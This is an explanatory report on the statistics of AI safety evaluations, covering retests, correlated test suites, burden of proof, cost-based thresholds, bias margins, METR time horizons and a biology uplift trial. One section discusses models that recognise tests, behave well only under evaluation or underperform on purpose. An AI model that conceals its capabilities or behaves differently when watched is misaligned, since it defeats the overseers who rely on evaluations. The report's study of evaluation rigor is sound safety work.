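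Retesting mainly raises the chance of passing for models near the limit. With 100 requests per attempt and at most 13 harmful answers allowed, a chat model with a true rate of 25% has only about a 2% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. Retesting also helps less when each attempt repeats the same requests instead of drawing new ones. If requests and runs each contribute half the variance, a model at the limit has about a 25% chance of passing at least one of ten runs of the same 100 requests, which is still five times the intended 5%.

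Putting all the requests in one test is better than allowing a retest, which a regulator might want out of fairness to safe models that fail by chance. With two attempts at the 83-request test, 96% of models at the 10% target pass at least once, but so do almost 10% of models at the limit. A single test with 166 requests passes about 98% of models at the target and 5% of those at the limit. If retests happen anyway, the evaluator can apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of attempts.

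Often nobody knows in advance how many attempts there will be. The evaluator can then allow a false-pass rate of 2.5% on the first attempt and halve the rate for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a zero-failure test with a failure-rate limit of 5%, the first attempt needs 72 trials without a failure, the second 86 and the third 99. This works only if the developer reports every attempt, including those on checkpoints it abandoned.

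Picking the checkpoint with the best score raises the false-pass rate, just as retesting does. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 20%, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 requests. The best of the 20 will typically have a measured rate of about 12.5%, low enough to pass. If the evaluator then tests only that checkpoint on new requests, the false-pass rate returns to 5%, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over. If that checkpoint fails and the developer submits the runner-up, the runner-up's test counts as a second attempt.

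### Several noisy tests of one criterion

Requiring a pass on every test makes sense when each test covers a separate requirement. It is less clearly right when all the tests are imperfect indicators of the same criterion. Pollanen's paper analyses this second case for a developer with many candidate models, each either acceptable or unacceptable. Every candidate takes $k$ tests, and the developer releases those that pass at least $r$. This is an r-of-k rule, and it becomes a pass-all rule when $r = k$. Pollanen warns that the rule does not justify waiving mandatory requirements, which need separate pass-all checks.

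In Pollanen's main example, an unacceptable model passes any single test 30% of the time and an acceptable one fails it 5% of the time. There are 1,000 unacceptable candidates and 10 acceptable ones. The developer wants 99% precision, where precision is the share of cleared models that are acceptable:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_+\sigma}{n_+\sigma+n_-q}$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable candidates, and $\sigma$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the rule clears an acceptable and an unacceptable one, respectively. The precision is a ratio of expected numbers, so the actual share of cleared models that are acceptable will vary from batch to batch. With eight independent tests and a pass-all rule, $\sigma$ is 0.95⁸ and $q$ is 0.3⁸. The developer can expect to clear 6.63 acceptable models and 0.07 unacceptable ones, a precision of 99.0%. Seven tests would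 give 97.0%, so eight is the minimum.

Tests of the same criterion are unlikely to be independent, because a flaw that escapes one benchmark tends to escape similar ones. Pollanen represents this with a hidden factor that all of a candidate's tests share. Candidate $i$ gets a latent score on test $j$ of

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\rho}\,\theta_i + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

and passes if the score is above a threshold. Both $\theta_i$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are standard normal, but $\theta_i$ is the same for all of the candidate's tests and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is new each time. For an unacceptable candidate, $\theta_i$ measures how hard its flaw is to detect. The latent correlation $\rho$ determines how much this matters.

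With $\rho$ = 0.3, an unacceptable candidate with an average $\theta$ passes each test about 27% of the time, while one with a $\theta$ of 2 passes each test about 75% of the time. The first has about a 3 in a trillion chance of passing all 20 tests, and the second has a 0.3% chance. Averaged over all unacceptable candidates, the chance is about 1 in 1,100, roughly 27 million times as high as with independent tests. Nearly all false passes come from the few candidates whose flaws are hardest to detect, and adding more tests of the same kind does little to prevent these passes.

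The table shows what 99% precision then requires. The last two columns give the most lenient rule that reaches it with 80 tests.

| Latent correlation | Tests needed under pass-all | Acceptable models cleared | Passes needed out of 80 | Acceptable models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% | 41 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% | 64 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% | 80 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% | not achievable | – |

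When the correlation is low, a large suite with a lenient rule is much better than a small pass-all suite, because it reaches the same precision and clears nearly every acceptable model. As the correlation rises, the rule has to become stricter to maintain that precision, until only pass-all is strict enough. Pollanen proves that, if the correlation is the same for acceptable and unacceptable candidates, each additional required pass raises precision, so a developer who looks only at precision will always choose pass-all. But as a pass-all suite grows, the share of acceptable models that it clears tends to zero. Pollanen recommends using the most lenient rule that meets the precision target, or reporting that no rule meets it.

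These numbers come from an assumed model, not from measurements of real release pipelines. The 30%, the 5% and the 100-to-1 ratio are illustrative. The model also assumes that all tests have the same error rates and that a single hidden factor accounts for all the correlation between them, whereas real suites may contain several clusters of related tests. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than exact figures such as 5,182.

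### Getting the correlation wrong

In another of Pollanen's examples, a developer has 500 checkpoints, 10 of them acceptable, and a suite of 12 tests with the same error rates as before. The developer assumes a latent correlation of 0.2, but the true correlation is 0.4.

| Rule | Precision if correlation is 0.2 | Expected false releases | Precision if correlation is 0.4 | Expected false releases |
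|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.937 | 0.4 | 0.616 | 4.3 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.792 | 2.3 | 0.402 | 12.8 |

Under the pass-all rule, the mistake lowers precision from 0.937 to 0.616 and raises the expected number of false releases from 0.4 to 4.3. It is more harmful than relaxing the rule to 11 of 12 would have been at the assumed correlation. Even the original precision of 0.937 is below a 99% target, which would require 22 tests at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4.

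The false-pass rate is low throughout, but a regulator who sees only that rate would not know what share of the cleared checkpoints is unacceptable. With a correlation of 0.4, the pass-all rule clears only 4.3 of 490 unacceptable checkpoints, or 0.9%. Yet almost four in ten of the checkpoints it clears are unacceptable, because so few of the checkpoints tested were acceptable.

The correlation is hard to measure. Public leaderboards mix good and bad models, and differences in overall quality make the scores look more correlated than they are within either group. Pass/fail verdicts lead to an underestimate, because the correlation between them is lower than the latent correlation. If half of a group passes each test, a latent correlation of 0.3 gives a verdict correlation of 0.19. In the main example, a developer who put 0.19 into the statistical model would plan for about 26 tests instead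 of 74.

### Certifying a rule from labelled models

Pollanen also describes a certificate that doesn't need the hidden-factor model. The developer fixes the tests and a shortlist of rules in advance, then applies the rules to a fresh collection of models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. For each rule, the developer calculates an exact upper bound on $q$ and an exact lower bound on $\sigma$, and puts both into the formula for precision. With 20 rules there are 40 bounds, so a Bonferroni correction gives each an error rate of 5%/40, or 0.125%. All the bounds then hold at once with at least 95% probability, so the developer can pick any rule whose precision is certified. The certificate covers a candidate drawn at random from the pool, but not one that the developer later picks from the cleared models by some other criterion.

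To show 99% precision when there are 100 unacceptable candidates per acceptable one, the developer needs about 221,000 labelled unacceptable models, none of which the rule clears. That assumes the developer has already shown that the rule clears at least 30% of acceptable models. If the rule clears only 9.7% of them, the number rises to about 682,000. Each label is for a whole model, not an output, and checkpoints from one training run don't automatically count as independent. Shortening the shortlist to a single rule would only reduce the 221,000 to about 122,000.

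So many unacceptable models are needed mostly because the precision target is high and acceptable candidates are rare. If half of the candidates were acceptable and 90% precision were enough, the same formula would require 198 unacceptable models for a shortlist of 20 rules, or 109 for a single rule. A developer might be able to collect that many small models with planted flaws, but would then have to show that the tests catch those flaws about as often as they catch flaws in the models it wants to release.

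## Where to set the threshold and who bears the burden of proof

All the designs described so far use a limit and a permitted false-pass rate that someone has already chosen. Whoever chooses them must also decide what happens to a model when the data are too weak to show which side of the limit it is on.

### Two defaults

When there is too little data, a model fails if the evaluator presumes it is dangerous, and the developer has to supply more. It passes if the evaluator presumes it is safe, and anyone who wants to hold it back has to find the evidence. The table gives the probability of a pass for two chat models under each default, using a 20% limit and exact tests at the 5% level.

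| Requests | Presumed dangerous: model at 10% | Presumed dangerous: model at 30% | Presumed safe: model at 10% | Presumed safe: model at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 50 | 62% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 57% |
| 100 | 88% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

With 400 requests the choice of default hardly matters for these two models. With 20 it decides most of the verdicts.

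Incentives are a strong reason to presume danger. The developer usually pays for the evaluation and decides how large it is, and a smaller test is easier to pass under a presumption of safety. Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites a precedent from medicine, where early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety until failures such as thalidomide led regulators to require trials with adequate power. Anthropic once explicitly accepted this burden of proof in *Reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, where it committed to "demonstrating that the Red Line Capabilities are not present" in its models.

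The best argument for presuming safety is that proving that a model lacks a capability may be impossible. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. A regulator who required proof of absence from tests alone might therefore never clear a capable model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring safety, which does not justify releasing the model. Delay also has drawbacks. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress in AI, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

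A law can fail to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive, without anyone noticing. InfoCom reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block a model's training or use if its capabilities exceed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. When the measurement is too imprecise to settle whether a model exceeds the limit, the model passes if the agency has to show that it does, but is blocked if the developer has to show that it doesn't.

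### A third verdict

An evaluator can run both tests on the same data and call the result inconclusive if neither is significant. With 100 requests and a limit of 20%, the chat model passes with at most 13 harmful answers and fails with 28 or more.

| True rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 35% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 20% (the limit) | 5% | 92% | 3% |
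| 25% | 0.2% | 72% | 28% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 30% | 70% |

Unlike a plain "fail", the third verdict distinguishes a model that did badly from one whose test was too small to support a conclusion. But the developer will still either release the model or not, so the evaluator needs a rule for inconclusive results before the test begins. If an inconclusive result permits release, the developer again gains from a small test.

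A safer rule treats an inconclusive result as a fail for the use the developer applied for. The developer may then collect a fixed amount of further data, with cut-offs that allow for the second look. The regulator might also permit a narrower release if the safeguards would be adequate even for a model above the limit. OpenAI took a similar approach to the cyber capability of its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026, taking precautions because it "cannot rule out" a critical level of capability. This approach is sensible because it does not wait for proof of danger. However, "cannot rule out" still needs to be quantified, since a weak enough test can't rule out anything.

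If the harm is too rare for any feasible benchmark to detect, more data will not resolve an inconclusive result. Kaur wants the laboratory to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

### A standard based on costs

The right default depends on how harmful each error is and how likely danger was before the test. Let $L$ be the loss from a false pass divided by the loss from a false fail. Let $O$ be the prior odds of danger, the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is acceptable. Multiplying $O$ by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ of the test result gives the odds of danger after the test, as with the clean results discussed earlier.

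If a false fail costs 1, clearing the model has an expected cost of $L$ times the probability that it is dangerous. Refusing it has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is acceptable. Clearing is therefore no more costly than refusing when $O\Lambda$ is at most $1/L$, which gives

$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L\,O}$$

With no data, $\Lambda$ is 1, so by default the rule clears a model only if $L\,O$ is at most 1. If a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false fail, the evaluator should presume the model is dangerous unless the probability of danger is already below about 1%.

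Kaur works through an example with $L$ = 100 and even odds, so $O$ is 1 and $\Lambda$ must be at most 0.01. When the acceptable harm rate is half the dangerous one, meeting that limit takes 915 clean trials if the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

A 5% false-pass rate is a much weaker standard in this case. If the dangerous failure rate is 1 in 100, meeting the standard takes 299 trials without a failure, and an acceptable model with half that failure rate would pass them all only 22% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.05/0.22, or about 0.22, so a pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 18%. Accepting the model is then justified only if a false pass is at most 4.5 times as bad as a false fail.

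A longer test that allows some failures is a better way to apply the stricter standard than requiring 915 trials without a failure, which the acceptable model has only a 1% chance of achieving. Each failure roughly doubles $\Lambda$, and each clean trial lowers it by about 0.5%. After 5,000 trials, $\Lambda$ is below 0.01 if the model has failed at most 29 times. The acceptable model passes this test about 82% of the time and the dangerous one about 0.1% of the time.

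Nobody knows $L$ or $O$. People disagree by orders of magnitude about how much harm a catastrophe would do, and there is no count of how many models at a given level turned out to be dangerous. But the number of clean trials needed grows only with the logarithm of $L\,O$, as the table shows for a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of half that.

| $L\,O$ | Highest permitted $\Lambda$ | Clean trials needed |
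|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4,602 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9,204 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 13,806 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 18,407 |

Raising $L\,O$ from 100 to 1,000 makes the test 50% longer. Setting the dangerous harm rate ten times lower would make it ten times as long, so the choice of that rate matters more than the disputed losses.

The objection is stronger when someone claims that danger is unlikely. Suppose a developer accepts $L$ = 100 but puts the prior odds of danger at 1 in 1,000. Then $L\,O$ is 0.1, and the rule clears the model without any test. A regulator who adopts the cost-based standard should therefore set $O$ itself, or require good evidence for a low value. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which laboratories state both $L$ and $O$.

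If the parties can't agree, the evaluator can publish $\Lambda$ and let each reader calculate $1/\Lambda$, the highest $L\,O$ at which release is justified. For a clean result on 520 prompts, when the harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, this limit is 1.3. Anyone who starts from even odds and thinks a false pass is twice as bad as a false fail would not be justified in releasing a model on that evidence alone.

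### Margins for sampling error and for bias

The usual 5% cut-off leaves a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the test grows. A test can also be biased, meaning that it would understate the harm rate even with unlimited data. If the measured rate may be too low by as much as $b$, the evaluator should subtract $b$ from the limit $p_0$ first and the sampling margin afterwards:

$$c = (p_0-b) - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{(p_0-b)(1-p_0+b)}{n}}$$

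For a limit of 20% and a possible bias of 3 percentage points, the cut-off is 10.8% with 100 requests and 16.4% with 10,000. It never rises above 17%, however many requests the evaluator adds.

Without the margin for bias, a larger test can be more likely than a small one to pass a model that should fail. Suppose a chat model gives harmful answers to 22% of requests in use but only 19% in testing. With 100 test requests and the ordinary cut-off, it passes about 8% of the time. With 10,000 requests, the cut-off rises to 19.3% and the model passes 81% of the time.

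One cause of bias is under-elicitation, where the evaluator's prompts and tools do not bring out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. No reasonable confidence interval around the 5% score would have included 71%.

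Evaluators must estimate this kind of margin from other evidence, such as how much earlier models improved when given better tools. The Frontier Model Forum report describes developers testing versions of a model with fewer refusals and extra fine-tuning for the capability of concern. It also suggests leaving a margin for later techniques, or treating the result as valid for a limited time. An expiry date makes sense for a model that passes narrowly. For example, the agent in the earlier cyberattack example completed 34.6% of its tasks against a limit of 40%, so new tools that improved its completion rate by a sixth would put it over the limit.

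A large margin for bias does little harm while a model is far from the limit, so *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easier tests or weak elicitation as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses the danger threshold. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart also accept that evaluators need only be better than attackers at bringing out the model's capabilities. That standard isn't enough for a model that acts on its own, because it may use abilities that no evaluator found.

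### Models that behave differently under test

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger recalls asking of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4: "if the model were deceptive and misaligned, wouldn't you have observed the same things". In terms of the cost-based standard, the question is whether $\Lambda$ is close to 1.

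Suppose a dangerous model has a probability $s$ of recognising the whole evaluation and behaving well throughout. It then produces a clean result with probability at least $s$, even in a test of a million prompts. An acceptable model produces one with probability at most 1, so

$$\Lambda_0 \ge s$$

If $s$ is 5%, a clean result can't bring the likelihood ratio below 0.05, so it can't meet Kaur's standard of 0.01. Only evidence about the concealment itself can lower $s$, so adding more prompts won't reduce it. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, looked for such evidence when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence in the results. Such checks can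 lower $s$ but can't show that it is zero.

### An early model of missed danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how far testing can lag behind a model's real capabilities. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity. A test can miss a danger but cannot report one that the model lacks, so the highest level detected is never above the true level $y_t$. If $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$, the probability of detecting that a model has crossed a limit $y^*$ is

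$$P(\text{detection}) = 1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

For example, if severity is measured in generations of models and the sensitivity is 2 per generation everywhere, the tests have a 63% chance of detecting a model half a generation over the limit, an 86% chance for a model one generation over, and a 95% chance for a model 1.5 generations over. The detected level is half a generation too low on average. To have a 95% chance of an alarm by the time a model reaches the limit, the evaluator would have to set the alarm 1.5 generations below the limit.

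A gap in the tests has a worse effect. If no test covers the first generation above the limit, the chance of detection stays at zero until a model is a full generation past the limit. Adding tests below the limit doesn't help. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend building tests for more severe dangers as well as those near the current frontier. They attribute poor detection partly to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between laboratories.

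The model is simple, and real dangers may not fit on one scale. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of detected levels will usually be hard to measure accurately. Their formula is therefore more useful for finding where tests are missing than for calculating a margin in percentage points.

### Thresholds in practice

The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, calls for both kinds of margin. It lists adequate sample sizes and measurements of statistical power among the signs of a rigorous evaluation. Separately, it requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. Developers choose the size of that margin, so two signatories could treat the same result very differently.

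Anthropic has changed its thresholds since it promised to demonstrate the absence of dangerous capabilities. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The report expresses the likelihood of several main claims in words, for example that unknown, severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". Under the cost-based standard with $L$ = 100, the remaining probability of danger must be below 1%, and readers may disagree about whether "very unlikely" means below 1%. Anthropic also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm, so the decision does not depend on this claim alone. It acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than it believes.

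METR's reviews show how an outsider can apply a presumption of danger. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a survey about the model's use weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR does not claim here that the model was dangerous, so the criticism matters only if the developer has to prove safety.

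Outsiders can seldom repeat such a review from public documents. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to combine it.

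In November 2026, Anthropic published advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says these evaluations help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, and warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the advice includes stating statistical uncertainty and checking AI graders against human experts.

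According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic fails a model on a simulated conversation if any of its responses is inappropriate. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with ten replies fails 9.6% of the time. A limit of 1% per conversation is therefore almost ten times as strict as a limit of 1% per reply. Anthropic also recommends measuring needless refusals, because a model could otherwise lower its harm rate simply by refusing more often. The harm rate and the rate of needless refusals then each need their own limit.

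### The interval for Claude Mythos Preview

METR measures an AI agent's capability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, judged by how long a person would take, that the agent completes half the time. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

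Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 24 hours. Mythos would fail if presumed dangerous, because the interval extends above the limit, and pass if presumed safe, because the interval also extends below it. The same is true of every limit between 8.5 and 55 hours, a more than sixfold range. The estimate is so uncertain because only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

The problem affects more than one model. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. New tasks would help but are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would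 take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Even a precise interval would leave out some bias. METR treats human completion times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the LessWrong forum, found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor would raise the upper end of Mythos's interval from 55 hours to about 127. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This suggests that the published figures may be too low, which is the dangerous direction of error for a sign-off test.

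The speed of progress was much less sensitive, since the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models alike largely cancels when the evaluator compares them, but it remains when the evaluator compares one model with an absolute limit.

The same margin, such as a threshold set at half the limit, may also give more warning at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

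### A biology trial with few successes

A randomized trial can measure directly whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices to attempt biology laboratory work with or without help from language models. Of the 77 with a model, 4 (5.2%) completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

Despite this result, the models may have helped. The 95% Wilson interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with a model to 7 points higher, and the upper end would mean that assistance roughly doubled the completion rate. If the models had doubled it, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a two-sided test at the 5% level would have detected the effect only about 28% of the time. For 80% power, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group.

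The trial had low power to detect a doubling largely because completion rates were low. If a third of the unassisted group had finished, a doubling would have been a difference of 33 percentage points, and the same 153 people would almost certainly have been enough to detect it. Easier tasks or partial credit for intermediate steps would make the trial more informative, provided those steps are the obstacles an attacker faces. The Frontier Model Forum report also advises caution with negative results from simulated threats, since a larger sample might reveal capabilities hidden by statistical noise.

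Based on this trial, the models would pass a "no detected harm" rule but not a non-inferiority test that allowed assistance to raise the completion rate by at most 3 percentage points. The participants used models from mid-2025, so a developer who cited the trial for a newer model would need a further margin to account for that model's greater capabilities.
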